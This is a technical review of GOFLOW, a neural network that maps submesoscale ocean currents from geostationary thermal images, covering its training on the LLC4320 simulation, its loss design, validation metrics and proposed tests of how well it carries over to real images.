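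Inversion has its own limit on the time between images. The heat equation applies at a single instant, so replacing ∂T/∂t with the difference between two images is accurate only if the pattern has moved a short distance. If a front 3 km wide moves 5 km, its old and new positions don't overlap. A companion paper, *A Nonlinear Model for Velocity Estimation from Infrared Image Sequences* (Chen, 2010), compared the temperature of each parcel of water at its starting point with the temperature at its estimated destination. On simulated images two hours apart, this reduced the errors and worked with a much finer grid. The test was easy because the simulated temperature drifted passively, with no sunshine or cooling.

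At one-hour intervals the displacement is small enough, but noise becomes the problem. The vapour correction described earlier can leave random errors of 0.18°C in each image, or 0.25°C in the difference between two. On a front of 0.2°C per kilometre, a 0.25°C error looks like a movement of 1.3 km in the hour, or a current of 0.35 m/s. On a faint filament of 0.01°C per kilometre, it looks like 7 m/s. Averaging over a hundred pixels would reduce these false velocities tenfold if the errors were independent, but it would also blur detail.

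Optical flow, which computer-vision researchers developed to measure motion in video, uses nearly the same equation. The basic version drops s, so it assumes that each parcel keeps its temperature exactly. It then finds the velocities that minimise

∫∫ [(∂T/∂t + u ∂T/∂x + v ∂T/∂y)² + α(|∇u|² + |∇v|²)] dx dy

The first part penalises any failure to explain the temperature changes, and the second penalises velocities that vary sharply from place to place. The number α sets the balance between them. Where the images contain little information about the current, the second part fills in velocities from the surroundings. This gives a complete map, but it also smooths out abrupt changes in velocity. The current can change direction within a few kilometres at a front, and smoothing that change weakens the estimated vorticity and convergence there.

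Some methods also penalise speed, which especially harms estimates of flow along fronts. Jiang and colleagues include such a penalty when they estimate the starting velocity for their temperature forecasts. On its own, the penalty would set the speed along temperature contours to zero, because zero is the smallest value and the images don't constrain that speed. This hardly affects temperature forecasts, since flow along a contour doesn't change the temperature, but it can ruin a map of currents. Sharma and colleagues describe two groups in the 1980s that chose the smallest flow that fitted a tracer. A later check found the result qualitatively wrong even for a simple uniform current.

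### RAFT-Ocean, an earlier deep network

About a year before GOFLOW was published, Ding, Zhao and Li (2025) presented RAFT-Ocean, a deep network that also maps submesoscale currents from geostationary images, in *Deep learning for submesoscale surface flow retrieval from geostationary satellite observations*. It adapts RAFT (recurrent all-pairs field transforms), a network for measuring motion in video. RAFT converts the surroundings of each pixel into a list of numbers that describe the local pattern. It compares every pixel in the first image with every pixel in the second, then repeatedly revises its estimate of the displacement, each time checking how good the match is near the latest estimate. RAFT-Ocean still matches patterns, as cross-correlation does, but it uses learned descriptions of them and estimates a separate velocity for every pixel.

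Compared with cross-correlation, RAFT-Ocean cut the end-point error (the length of the difference between the estimated and true velocity vectors) by more than 65 percent and the error in direction by more than 55 percent. Ding and colleagues then applied the network to hourly maps of chlorophyll from South Korea's geostationary ocean-colour imagers. The resulting currents were finer and more continuous than those from altimetry. They also matched the filaments of plankton in the images, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the network had derived the currents from those filaments.

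Ding, He and colleagues (2024) had already built a network closely related to RAFT-Ocean for mesoscale eddies, using hourly colour images with 500 m pixels. *Physically-constrained flow learning reveals diurnal submesoscale surface currents from geostationary satellite observations* (Ding, 2025) later added a constraint on divergence. The constrained network's velocity errors were 44 percent lower than cross-correlation's, and its direction errors were 38 percent lower. It retained useful detail down to about 4 km, compared with 60 to 80 km for cross-correlation. The percentages may come from different tests than RAFT-Ocean's, so RAFT-Ocean's larger improvements don't show that the constraint made the network worse.

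Ocean colour makes tracking much easier. The newer Korean imager has 250 m pixels, so a current of 0.5 m/s moves the pattern about seven pixels in an hour, and whole-pixel matching would resolve speed in steps of 0.07 m/s. But colour comes from reflected sunlight, so it can't be mapped at night. Plankton also grow, die and change depth, so colour has its own source term.

So the hourly geostationary images, the deep network and the submesoscale target all predate GOFLOW. GOFLOW added a way to map these currents with thermal images from a weather satellite, which can be taken day and night but have pixels at least eight times as wide. It also dropped RAFT's matching step. Its network, a U-Net, takes three temperature images and directly estimates the velocity at the time of the middle one, so it can use any feature that helps predict the current, whether or not that feature moves.

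### What a trained network can add

The most valuable of those features is the shape of the pattern. In a simulated ocean, as in the real one, a sharp front usually has a current running along it, with the warm water on the current's right in the northern hemisphere. A network trained on many simulated fronts and their currents can learn which speeds go with which shapes. It can then estimate the speed of the flow along a straight front, even though that flow contributes nothing to the heat equation.

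The University of Rhode Island describes the GOFLOW network as having learned how temperature patterns shift as the water moves, but that is only half of what it can do. The images contain direct evidence of flow across a front. When the flow runs along a straight front, the network relies on learned association instead of tracking, and supplies a speed that was typical of similar-looking fronts in the simulation.

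A rough calculation shows how much room for error this leaves. When a front is in geostrophic balance, the current at the surface is faster than the current at depth H by

ΔV = (gα/f) |∇T| H

Here α is the fraction by which seawater expands per degree of warming, about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the formula assumes that the temperature contrast stays the same down to H and that salinity is uniform. With a gradient of 0.2°C per kilometre at 38 degrees north, a front 50 m deep adds 0.27 m/s and one 200 m deep adds 1.1 m/s, though the two could look identical from space. If salinity varies, warm, salty water can be exactly as dense as the cold, fresher water beside it. The front between them would look sharp in a thermal image but have no such current.

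The network may be able to narrow the possibilities, since deep and shallow fronts probably differ in their width, meanders and the small eddies that grow on them. Oceanographers have long used physical theory for a similar purpose. A figure in *Remote sensing of ocean surface currents* (2018), from the Barcelona research centre BEC, shows currents from cross-correlation beside currents calculated by filtering a single thermal image, which provides no motion to track. The filter applies the same rule to every pattern, whereas a trained network can apply different rules to a Gulf Stream meander and a small spiral eddy.

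Association can even recover divergence, which the geostrophic formula does not give. The U-Net that Yaradoddi and colleagues trained on sea surface height and other data reproduced the surface divergence in their simulation with a correlation of 0.87. But the U-Net relied heavily on wind data, and leaving them out raised its error in surface speed by 57 percent. GOFLOW has no wind input, so it has to detect wind-driven currents from how they move or reshape the temperature pattern.

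Giving the network the same image three times would help to separate association from tracking. A network that only tracked movement would find none, so any current in its map would have to come from the shape of the pattern.

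## Training the network on a simulated ocean

A network needs many examples in which both the temperature pattern and the currents are known to learn which go together. Real measurements can't supply enough of them. Coastal radar covers only water near the shore, which is a poor guide to the Gulf Stream. Drifting buoys do cross the Gulf Stream, and *Frequency dependence of near-surface oceanic kinetic energy* (Arbic, Elipot and colleagues, 2022) uses an archive of about 166 million hourly buoy velocities recorded worldwide from 1987 to 2020. But the buoys are so far apart that the area covered by a single satellite image rarely contains enough of them to show the shape of a small eddy.

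An ocean simulation gives the temperature and the velocity at every grid point. The simulation behind GOFLOW, LLC4320, has at least 230,000 points in a 10-degree square, so one month of hourly output from that square contains as many surface velocities as the whole buoy archive. (This flatters the simulation, because neighbouring values are nearly copies of each other.)

### The LLC4320 simulation

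LLC4320 is a run of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's general circulation model, which calculates how water moves, mixes, warms and cools. It is named after its latitude-longitude-polar cap (LLC) grid, which consists of 13 square tiles with 4,320 points along each side. *An evaluation of the LLC4320 global ocean simulation* (Gallmeier, Prochaska and colleagues, 2023) reports that it has 90 vertical levels and about 22 billion cells. The nominal grid spacing is 1/48 of a degree, or about 1.8 km in the Gulf Stream. The levels near the surface are about 1 m thick, thin enough to capture some of the daily warming by the sun.

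The model's developers started from a coarser simulation that they had fitted to ocean observations, refined the grid in stages, and ran the final version with a time step of 25 seconds. Its hourly output covers September 2011 to November 2012. Arbic and colleagues believed in 2022 that it had required more computation than any other ocean simulation, which explains why it covers only about a year.

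Winds and other weather data, updated every six hours, drive the simulated ocean from above. Sources differ on where these data came from. NASA's *West Atlantic Pre-SWOT Level-4 Hourly MITgcm LLC4320 Native Grid 2km Oceanographic Dataset* lists ERA-Interim, a fairly coarse reconstruction of past weather. Papers by Gallmeier and colleagues and by Arbic and colleagues list the operational analysis of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which has a much finer grid of 0.14 degrees. The second account is more likely right because Dimitris Menemenlis, who ran the simulation, co-wrote both papers.

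After its start, LLC4320 ran without observations to correct it. Its eddies on a given date therefore don't match those in the real Atlantic, so nobody could train a network by pairing real satellite images with simulated currents. Both the temperatures and the currents in every training example have to come from the simulation. This approach depends on simulated temperatures and currents being related in the same way as those in the real ocean.

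Gallmeier and colleagues tested how realistic the simulation's temperature patterns are. They took 2.85 million nearly cloud-free satellite images, each covering a square 144 km wide, and matched each with a simulated image from the same place and time of year. A neural network then scored every image by how common its pattern was. The typical scores of the satellite and simulated images agreed, within the expected scatter, over 65 percent of the ocean.

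The Gulf Stream was one of the exceptions. At 70 degrees west, the simulated current lies about 250 km south of the real current's average position because it leaves the coast too early. This may not seriously harm GOFLOW, because the network's inputs are temperature images without a latitude or longitude, so it has no direct way of learning where the Gulf Stream should be. The error could still matter if the waters on either side of the simulated current differ from those on either side of the real one, since that would change the current strength associated with a given temperature contrast. The simulated Gulf Stream also fades abruptly near 62 degrees west, so training examples from further east would contain few strong meanders.

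The simulation also smooths out its smallest features. A model needs several grid points to represent an eddy, and Gallmeier and colleagues don't expect LLC4320 to properly resolve anything much smaller than 10 km. GOES-East can show features of about 6 km in the Gulf Stream. The network may therefore be applied to real eddies of 6 to 10 km after training only on weakened versions of them.

The simulation also has errors in its fast motions. Arbic and colleagues compared it with drifting buoys and found up to four times too much energy in currents with a period of about half a day, which are mostly tidal. The excess falls to about a factor of two with a wider frequency band, which allows for the smearing of the tidal signal by the buoys' drift. Part of the excess comes from a set-up mistake that made the tidal forcing 11 percent too strong. Energy grows with the square of the forcing, so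 this would add only about 24 percent to the energy. Most of the excess probably comes from a missing source of drag, which in the real ocean takes energy from the tides as small internal waves break.

The simulation's wind-driven circular currents are too weak. After a gust, surface water keeps circling at a rate close to the Coriolis frequency f, about once every 19 hours at 38 degrees north. Six-hourly weather data miss many of the quick wind changes that start this motion. As a result, GOFLOW probably had too few training examples in which a whole temperature pattern slides sideways without changing shape, and these are the examples that would teach a network to measure movement.

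### From three images to a velocity map

GOFLOW's U-Net maps the current at the time of the middle image of its three. This is the best choice because the change in temperature at that moment can be estimated from the images on either side:

∂T/∂t ≈ (T₃ − T₁) / (2 hours)

Spanning two hours also reduces the effect of noise. The real pattern moves twice as far as in one hour while the noise stays the same, so the false current of 0.35 m/s calculated earlier for a moderate front falls to about 0.18 m/s. But a map for noon has to wait for the one o'clock image.

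A U-Net is built from convolutions. Each convolution replaces the value at a pixel with a weighted sum of the values in a small square around it, usually three by three pixels, and the same weights apply everywhere in the image. The first convolution can subtract the earliest image from the latest, or one pixel from its neighbour. These differences approximate the rates of change in time and space that appear in the heat equation. Many convolutions run in parallel, each producing its own map of some feature. A non-linear step follows, typically setting negative values to zero. Without it, a stack of convolutions could compute only a single large weighted sum.

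The U shape comes from shrinking the maps and then enlarging them between convolutions. For example, the U-Net of Yaradoddi and colleagues, who worked with the same simulation, starts with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and halves the width four times, to 4 pixels. At the bottom of the U, every value depends on the whole patch, which is 128 km across, so the network can use the position of a large eddy when it estimates the current at one pixel. The network then doubles the width four times, back to 64. After each doubling, it joins the enlarged map to the map of the same size from the shrinking stage, which restores the exact positions of fronts that shrinking had blurred. A last step turns the features at each pixel into u and v.

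GOFLOW's network is small. *Codebase for training GOFLOW* includes the trained weights, and its largest file is 4.4 MB, which can hold at most about 1.1 million weights at the usual four bytes each. The final network of Yaradoddi and colleagues has 120 million. A network as small as GOFLOW's should run quickly on an ordinary computer, and it has less capacity to memorise its training examples.

Training starts with random weights. The computer gives the network three simulated temperature images, compares the network's velocities with the simulated ones, and reduces the difference to a single number, the loss. It then calculates how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger or smaller, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of repetitions, the network produces velocities close to the simulation's, as measured by the loss.

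### Why the loss has two parts

The obvious loss is the average squared difference between predicted and true velocity. It has a well-known flaw. Suppose the images show a round patch of cold water and contain no clue to whether it spins clockwise or anticlockwise, so that in training the two are equally common. At the eddy's eastern edge, the true northward velocity v is either +0.5 or −0.5 m/s. If the network predicts p, its expected squared error is

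½(p − 0.5)² + ½(p + 0.5)² = p² + 0.25

The expected error is smallest when p is zero. The same is true at every other point, so the prediction with the lowest expected error shows no eddy, even though there certainly is one. Guessing a direction at full strength would double the expected error from 0.25 to 0.5.

When the clues only partly indicate which way an eddy spins, the best prediction is a weakened eddy. If 80 percent of patches with the same clues spin anticlockwise, the best prediction at the eastern edge is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.3 m/s, and the predicted eddy has only 36 percent of the true energy. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. If a prediction can reach a correlation of ρ with the truth, its squared error is lowest when its amplitude is ρ times the true amplitude. At a correlation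 of 0.5, the prediction therefore has a quarter of the true energy.

Uncertainty about position has the same effect, and it hits small features hardest. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a formula for a wavy pattern in the wrong place. On a flat map, for a pattern of amplitude A and wavelength L that is off by a distance d, it becomes

average squared error = A² [1 − cos(2πd/L)]

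Leaving the pattern out altogether gives a mean squared error of A²/2, which is smaller than the error from misplacing it whenever the position error d exceeds a sixth of the wavelength. For a chain of small eddies that repeats every 12 km, this limit is 2 km, the width of one satellite pixel at the finest resolution. For mesoscale eddies that repeat every 240 km, it is 40 km. A network that minimises squared error will therefore keep the large eddies and fade out the small ones that GOFLOW is meant to find.

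According to *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set*, GOFLOW's loss has a second part, which compares the energy at each scale. A Fourier transform splits the velocity map into waves of different lengths, and the spectrum E(k) is the energy in waves of wavenumber k (the number of waves per unit distance). A typical loss of this kind is

L = average of |û − u|² + λ × average of [ln Ê(k) − ln E(k)]²

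where u is the true velocity vector, hats mark the prediction, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. The logarithm matters because large eddies hold far more energy than small ones. Suppose there is a hundred times less energy at 10 km than at 100 km. In a plain squared comparison, losing half the energy at 10 km would count for a ten-thousandth as much as losing half at 100 km. With logarithms both cost the same.

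This loss gives a different answer for the eddy of unknown spin. If the true energy is 1 and the predicted energy is Ê, the first part of the loss averages Ê + 1 and the second is λ(ln Ê)². The total is lowest when the predicted eddy has about 70 percent of the true energy for λ = 1, or about 27 percent for λ = 0.1. The prediction now contains an eddy, but its direction is still as likely to be wrong as right, because clockwise and anticlockwise eddies of the same size and speed have identical spectra. Moving the eddy 50 km also leaves its spectrum unchanged. The spectral term doesn't ensure that the missing energy goes into an eddy either, because speckle of the right scale in calm water would also satisfy it.

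A GOFLOW map can therefore look sharp where the images hold little information. This is a drawback for users, because a blurred map at least fades where the currents are uncertain. If GOFLOW's currents have a realistic amount of energy at small scales, that is partly because the loss rewarded the network for it during training, so the energy alone doesn't show that the eddies are real.

Weather forecasters have more experience with this trade-off. Subich and colleagues write the squared error at each scale as

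(a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c)

where a and b are the predicted and true amplitudes, and c, the coherence, measures how well the two patterns line up. The second term is the source of the blurring, because a network can reduce it simply by making a smaller. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, halving the amplitude lowers the error from 1 to 0.75. They replaced ab with the larger of a² and b², so that halving the amplitude raises the error from 1 to 1.25. After retraining with this loss, the forecasting network GraphCast could resolve features of 160 km instead of 1,250 km. *FastNet* (2025) reports that a spectral loss brought back fine detail in another weather model and raised its ordinary error by only a few percent. These results suggest that the sharpness is worth having, provided that users know that detail and accuracy are different things.

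### Which training choices help

Yaradoddi and colleagues look most closely at how such a network should be trained. Their network infers currents from sea surface height, temperature and wind instead of from a sequence of thermal images. They trained it on the first ten months of data from a region of about 256 by 384 km and tested it on the last three months. The table shows the errors at a depth of 53 m as they added choices one at a time.

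| Method | Speed error (m/s) | Correlation with true vorticity | Correlation with true divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geostrophic formula | 0.069 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Plain U-Net | 0.068 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| + rotated and randomly placed patches | 0.056 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| + predicting only the departure from geostrophy | 0.056 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| + penalties on vorticity and divergence errors | 0.052 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
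| + larger network and longer training | 0.049 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The plain U-Net was no better than the formula. It began to memorise the training period almost immediately, and its results on other months stopped improving after one to five passes through the data. More varied training examples solved this problem. Rotating a patch by 90 degrees gives a new example that obeys the same physics, as long as the velocity arrows turn with it. Mirror images don't work, because they reverse the spin of every eddy but not the rotation of the Earth. GOFLOW could also be trained on rotated patches, although pixels stretched by the satellite's slanting view don't rotate as neatly.

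The penalties improved divergence the most. They compare the vorticity and divergence of the predicted flow with the true values at every pixel, which emphasizes small scales. A velocity error that varies over 10 km produces ten times as much vorticity error as an equally large one that varies over 100 km, and a hundred times as much once squared. Unlike a spectrum, the penalties depend on where each feature lies, so a misplaced eddy increases them. But they are squared errors, so the network still has an incentive to fade uncertain features. The sharpest fronts in the final network's maps were too smooth, with strain exceeding half of f at 3.7 percent of pixels, compared with 5.8 percent in the simulation. GOFLOW's spectral loss discourages fading but ignores where features lie, so a network trained with both kinds of term would be worth trying.

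At the surface, the final network's speed error was 0.051 m/s, 59 percent less than the geostrophic formula's. Wind was the most useful of the extra inputs, but even without it the network clearly beat the formula, with an error of 0.080 m/s. Temperature didn't help there, and leaving it out lowered the error slightly, to 0.049 m/s. This is weak evidence about how well GOFLOW can work from three temperature images alone, because this network already had sea surface height and received only one temperature image, which can't show movement.

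Yaradoddi and colleagues also showed that a poorly chosen test can make a network look more accurate than it is. In a separate experiment, they divided the patches at random between training and testing, and the error was nearly five times smaller than in later, unseen months. The ocean changes little in an hour, and 96 percent of the test patches had a nearly identical patch in the training set from an hour before or after. Averaging between those neighboring patches, without a network, gave an error of 0.013 m/s, lower than that of the comparable networks. GOFLOW's scores come from held-out LLC4320 data, so their reliability depends on how far apart the training and test data were in time or space.

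### When simulated habits meet real images

The main risk is that the network has learned the simulation's errors along with the physics. Testing on LLC4320 can't reveal this, even when the test data are well separated from the training data. For example, if simulated fronts are too shallow, the network will learn to associate a given temperature contrast with too weak a current. It will then underestimate currents in real images, even if it scores perfectly on simulated ones. Small eddies are a particular concern because SWOT measurements suggest that simulations make them too weak.

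Simulated images also lack the cloud, detector noise and slanted pixels of real ones unless somebody adds them. When Gallmeier and colleagues compared LLC4320 with satellite images, they added random noise of 0.04°C to the simulated temperatures, but later suspected that this was too little for calm regions. Noise from the vapour correction in a geostationary image could be several times larger. A network trained on clean images may treat this noise as real filaments and produce false currents.

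Training on simulations has given fairly encouraging results in altimetry. Febvre, Le Sommer and colleagues (2023), in *Training neural mapping schemes for satellite altimetry with simulation data*, trained the same kind of network separately on six simulations, then used each version to map the real Gulf Stream from the tracks of five altimeters. They checked the maps against a sixth altimeter, whose data they had held back. All six versions beat the standard maps, and the more realistic simulations gave better results. The best version resolved features as small as 98 km, compared with 151 km for the standard maps.

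This type of network had improved on the standard maps' resolution by 47 percent within a simulation, but by only about 35 percent on real data. Other methods in the comparison showed no such drop. The best version was trained on a simulation without tides, while LLC4320's tides are too strong. However, Febvre and colleagues were making daily maps, in which tides are mostly a nuisance, whereas an hourly map of the real current has to include them.

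The comparison probably makes GOFLOW's task look easier than it is. An altimeter measures the quantity that Febvre and colleagues were mapping, so real measurements constrained their maps along every track. A real temperature image contains no velocity measurements, and along a straight front GOFLOW's estimate depends entirely on its training.

One remedy is to train the network on a simulation first and then adjust it with real currents. *Drift Field Net* (2026), which itself learns currents from buoys and satellites, mentions recent work in which networks learn from an ocean model what a plausible sea looks like, then use buoy measurements to choose among the possibilities. Buoy measurements would add their own errors because wind pushes buoys through the water, especially those that have lost the underwater drogue that helps them move with the current. But these errors differ from a simulation's,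 so the measurements might correct some of what the simulation gets wrong.

### Tests that would expose the habits

Running GOFLOW on a different simulation would directly test whether it has learned something peculiar to LLC4320. If it has, its errors should grow sharply. *Inversion of sea surface currents from satellite-derived SST-SSH synergies with 4DVarNets* (2022) uses a simulation called NATL60, which covers part of the Gulf Stream from October 2012 to September 2013 and comes from a different ocean model. A pair of related simulations, eNATL60, would be even more informative. They differ mainly in that only one includes tides, so comparing GOFLOW's errors on the two would show how much tides matter. A good result would not be conclusive, since all ocean models smooth out their smallest eddies and may share other faults.

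Testing in a new region is also demanding. Ventrella, López and Hernández-García (2026), in *Estimating Vertical Ocean Velocity from Horizontal Currents*, trained a neural network to estimate vertical motion in one part of a simulated Mediterranean and tested it in two others. At the deepest levels, the network beat a simple linear formula in one of these regions but not in the other, the Alboran Sea, where Atlantic water flows in through the Strait of Gibraltar. The network's extra flexibility helped only where the new region resembled the training region. They also tested the network on other seasons. GOFLOW needs this test too, because LLC4320 contains only one full winter.

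Latitude would be the first thing to check with GOFLOW. The current that balances a given front is proportional to 1/f, where f is the Coriolis parameter, so the same front carries a current 1.8 times as fast at 20 degrees north as at 38. A network trained on the Gulf Stream without latitude as an input could underestimate the faster current by almost half. South of the equator it could also get the direction wrong, because the warm water there lies on the current's left instead of its right. A user could correct for this by flipping the southern image from north to south, running the network and flipping the resulting currents back, since the flipped image has the northern arrangement of warm water and current.

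The easiest tests use only the images. If the three frames were played backwards, a network that only tracked motion would reverse every current, while one that relied only on shapes would barely change its answer. Half the sum of the forward and backward maps roughly estimates the part that comes from shape, and half their difference estimates the part that comes from motion. For example, if the network gave a current along a front of 1.0 m/s forwards and 0.6 m/s in the same direction backwards, shape would account for about 0.8 m/s and motion for 0.2 m/s. The split is only approximate because the network is not linear and a reversed ocean is unlike anything in its training. The repeated-frame test suggested earlier partly avoids the second problem, because repeated frames look like still water.

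A third version would slide the repeated frame along at a known speed, for example one 2 km pixel an hour. The shapes stay the same, so a network that measures motion properly should add 0.56 m/s in that direction everywhere compared with the still version. If it added much less, its maps would tend to miss currents that carry a whole pattern along, such as tides and the circling motion that follows a gust of wind. This test would be particularly useful because LLC4320 has too much tidal motion and too little of the circling motion.

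### What other researchers can rerun

Outsiders could do most of this now. *Codebase for training GOFLOW* provides the Python code and the final weights, which are enough to run the network on new images or altered frames. The data record contains the network's predictions for the held-out part of LLC4320 and the true simulated fields, so anyone can recalculate the errors or find where they are largest. It also contains the satellite temperatures and predicted currents for 2023.

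Retraining the network takes more effort because researchers have to email the team to request the training data, a small, preprocessed piece of LLC4320. The full simulation is public, and NASA distributes hourly output for part of the western Atlantic, so another group could assemble a similar set with enough work. A new set would be better for testing how much the results depend on the team's selection of data, but repeating the training exactly would require the original subset.

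## Checking the maps against ships, altimeters and the simulation

The GOFLOW team compared the network's currents with parts of the LLC4320 simulation kept out of its training, 2023 ship measurements from the Gulf Stream region, and maps from AVISO. None of these checks would be enough alone, because the network was trained on other parts of the same simulation, a ship measures only along a line, and AVISO's maps are too coarse to show a small eddy.

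### The held-out simulation

*GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set* contains no scores, but anyone can calculate them from the predicted and true fields in its files. Of the three checks, only the comparison with the simulation can test a complete map, including its small eddies and quantities such as vorticity, which depend on how the current varies in two directions.

A low error here would show that temperature patterns and currents are closely associated in LLC4320, but not that the images determine the current. Yaradoddi and colleagues give the same warning about networks that infer velocity from sea surface height.

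### How to score a current map

The most common score is the root-mean-square error:

RMSE = √(average of |û − u|²)

Here û is the velocity vector on the map and u is the true one. Some studies calculate the error separately for the eastward and northward components, which gives smaller numbers. Rosquete-Estevez, Crespin and colleagues, in *Eulerian and Lagrangian Assessment of Arctic Surface Current Products Using Drifter Observations*, tested six sets of current maps against 742 drifting buoys. AVISO's error was 0.125 m/s eastward and 0.126 m/s northward, but 0.178 m/s for the whole vector. GOFLOW's error can be compared directly with another method's only if both are calculated the same way.

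Correlation measures how closely two sets of currents vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. It ignores differences in overall strength, so a map that showed every current at half its true speed would still score 1.

Direction error is the angle between the two velocity arrows. It is unreliable in slow water. A sideways error of 0.05 m/s turns a current of 1 m/s by 3 degrees, but it turns a current of 0.05 m/s by 45 degrees. The score can also fail to separate good maps from bad ones. ESA's *Gulf Stream region*, a set of results from a European Space Agency data challenge, compares six products with measured currents at a depth of 15 m. The correlation for speed ranged from 0.56 to 0.69, while the spread in direction error stayed between 42.7 and 43.8 degrees. The product with the highest correlation, NeurOST, also had the largest direction spread. (NeurOST uses a neural network to combine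 altimetry with sea surface temperature.)

These three scores mix all sizes of eddy together. The spectrum separates them, but it measures only how much energy a map has at each scale. To find out whether the energy is in the right place, a judge needs the coherence at each scale:

c(k) = Re⟨û*ₖ · uₖ⟩ / √(⟨|ûₖ|²⟩ ⟨|uₖ|²⟩)

The subscript k marks the part of each velocity field made of waves with wavenumber k. The star denotes the complex conjugate, Re the real part, and the angle brackets an average over many maps and wave directions. The value of c is 1 if the waves on the map line up with the true ones and 0 if they are unrelated.

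This is the same c as in the previous section's weather-forecasting formula, where the squared error at one scale was (a − b)² + 2ab(1 − c). If a map has the right amplitude, a = b and the error is 2b²(1 − c). A blank map has a = 0, so its error is b². At any scale, then, a map with the right amplitude has a smaller error than a blank one only if c is above 0.5.

### An eddy 5 km out of place

Suppose a small eddy spins fastest 3 km from its centre, at 0.5 m/s. A convenient formula for its speed at a distance r from the centre is

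v(r) = V (r/R) exp(½ − r²/2R²)

with V = 0.5 m/s and R = 3 km. Now suppose a map shows this eddy with exactly the right size, shape and speed, but a distance d away from its true position. Dividing the map's squared error by that of a map with no eddy gives

2[1 − (1 − s)e⁻ˢ], where s = d²/4R²

For d = 5 km, s is 0.69 and the ratio is 1.70, so the map with the eddy is worse than the blank one. The table gives the scores over a square 30 km wide, along with those of some other imperfect maps.

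| Map | RMSE (m/s) | Correlation | Energy, compared with the truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No eddy | 0.146 | undefined | 0% |
| Correct eddy, 5 km off | 0.190 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Same position error, 15% of the true speed | 0.144 | 0.15 | 2% |
| Right position, half the true speed | 0.073 | 1 | 25% |
| Right position, spinning the wrong way | 0.292 | −1 | 100% |

Displacing this eddy by 1.12R, or 3.4 km, produces as large an error as leaving it out. For a larger, mesoscale eddy with R = 40 km, a 5 km displacement produces an error only an eighth as large as leaving it out.

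Maps of ocean currents can misplace eddies by about 5 km. *Intercomparison of Three SWOT-Derived Level-4 Products* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three experimental sets of maps that combine SWOT's data with conventional altimetry. In one case study, SWOT had detected two eddies about 10 km across, south of the Gulf Stream. Only 4DvarNET, the product that relies on a neural network, showed them as closed eddies, with their centres about 0.05 degrees (roughly 5 km) from their positions in the SWOT data. In the calm open ocean, however, 4DvarNET's velocity errors were 1 to 2 percent higher than those of the other two products. Misplaced eddies could explain part of this difference. Wu and colleagues also suspect that the network amplifies noise, since its vorticity in calm regions was more than 60 percent higher than the others'.

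Whether a map with a misplaced eddy is worse than a map without the eddy depends on the user. A rescue team would be better off with the map that omits it, but a biologist counting the small eddies in a region would prefer the map that includes it. It therefore helps to match up eddies and report their position and strength errors separately, as Wu and colleagues did in their case studies.

### Why a realistic spectrum proves little

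In the table, the displaced eddy and the one spinning the wrong way have the two highest errors, even though both have exactly the right energy and would also have the right spectrum. GOFLOW's training loss rewarded a realistic spectrum, so a good spectral match on held-out data mainly shows that the training worked.

A simple control shows the problem by splitting a true current map into waves, shifting each wave by a random amount and adding them up again. The new map has the same spectrum as the original, but the eddies are all misplaced or missing. Its coherence with the original averages zero, and its RMSE is about 1.4 times that of a blank map.

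Average speed can be misleading in the same way. In the Arctic comparison, the buoys averaged 0.143 m/s. The product GlobCurrent matched this average exactly, yet its vector error was 0.147 m/s. NeurOST averaged only 0.095 m/s, about a third too low, but had the smallest vector error of the six, 0.122 m/s.

The transfer of energy between large and small eddies is a harder statistic to reproduce, because it depends on how the eddies line up with the flow that stretches them. Yaradoddi and colleagues found that their U-Net reproduced this transfer in LLC4320, while the geostrophic formula misrepresented it. But the statistic doesn't test whether features are in the right place, so a map with every feature moved 50 km east would still pass.

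### Pixel size and effective resolution

A map's effective resolution is the smallest scale at which its features are mostly real, and it is usually much coarser than the map's grid. Software can put AVISO's currents on a 100 m grid without adding any information about the ocean. NeurOST's grid spacing is a tenth of a degree, about 11 km from north to south, but Martin and colleagues give its effective resolution around southern Africa as 90 to 120 km.

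These lengths are wavelengths. One wavelength spans an eddy and its oppositely spinning neighbour, so the smallest eddy that NeurOST can resolve there is about 45 to 60 km across.

If the truth is available, c = 0.5 is a natural threshold for the limit, because below it a full-strength map does worse than a blank one. Without the truth, researchers can compare the signal with its estimated uncertainty. *Isolating Balanced Ocean Dynamics in SWOT Data* (2025) separates the slowly changing part of SWOT's sea level signal from noise and waves. The spectra of the signal and its uncertainty cross at a wavelength of 36 km, and at shorter wavelengths the uncertainty is larger than the signal. SWOT's standard data come on a much finer 2 km grid.

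Juhl, Müller and colleagues (2026) compared daily global maps in *Evaluation of global satellite-derived geostrophic ocean current products* and found that effective resolution also depends on how a team processes its data. GOFLOW's pixels are roughly 2 km wide, but that is only a lower limit on its effective resolution. The held-out data can show the effective resolution in the simulation, but it will probably be coarser for real images because of cloud and noise.

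### Rerunning the held-out check

The public dataset is 1.2 GB, small enough for a laptop. It consists of two NetCDF files, a standard format for gridded data, which Python's xarray library can open. The file for this check is "testset_llc4320_0.2.nc". A reasonable procedure would be:

1. Compare the downloaded files with the checksums in the record, then list the variables, units and times. Recalculate vorticity from the velocities to confirm the grid spacing and to find out whether the stored values are already divided by f. The satellite file also has "0.2" in its name, so this is more likely a setting of the network than the fraction of data held out. It's worth asking the team.
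2. Ask which dates and areas the team used for training, since test maps from the hours between training maps would make the scores too good. For the same reason, treat several days as one sample when estimating uncertainty.
3. Calculate the RMSE, correlation and direction error. Leave out water slower than about 0.1 m/s when calculating the direction error.
4. Score some simple rivals in the same way: a blank map, the average of the true currents over the test period, and the true currents smoothed to 150 km. The smoothed map imitates a perfect altimeter product, so GOFLOW should beat it if its fine detail is useful.
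5. Subtract the average from each map, fade the edges to zero and apply a Fourier transform. Average over all the maps to get the spectra and c(k), and find the wavelength at which c falls to 0.5.
6. Repeat step 5 with each predicted map paired with a true map from a different month. The spectra should barely change, while the coherence at small scales should fall to about zero. If it doesn't, the two sets share some fixed pattern that has nothing to do with skill.
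7. If the file includes temperature, split the velocity error into the parts along and across the fronts. The images contain little direct evidence of flow along a front, so the error should be larger in that direction.

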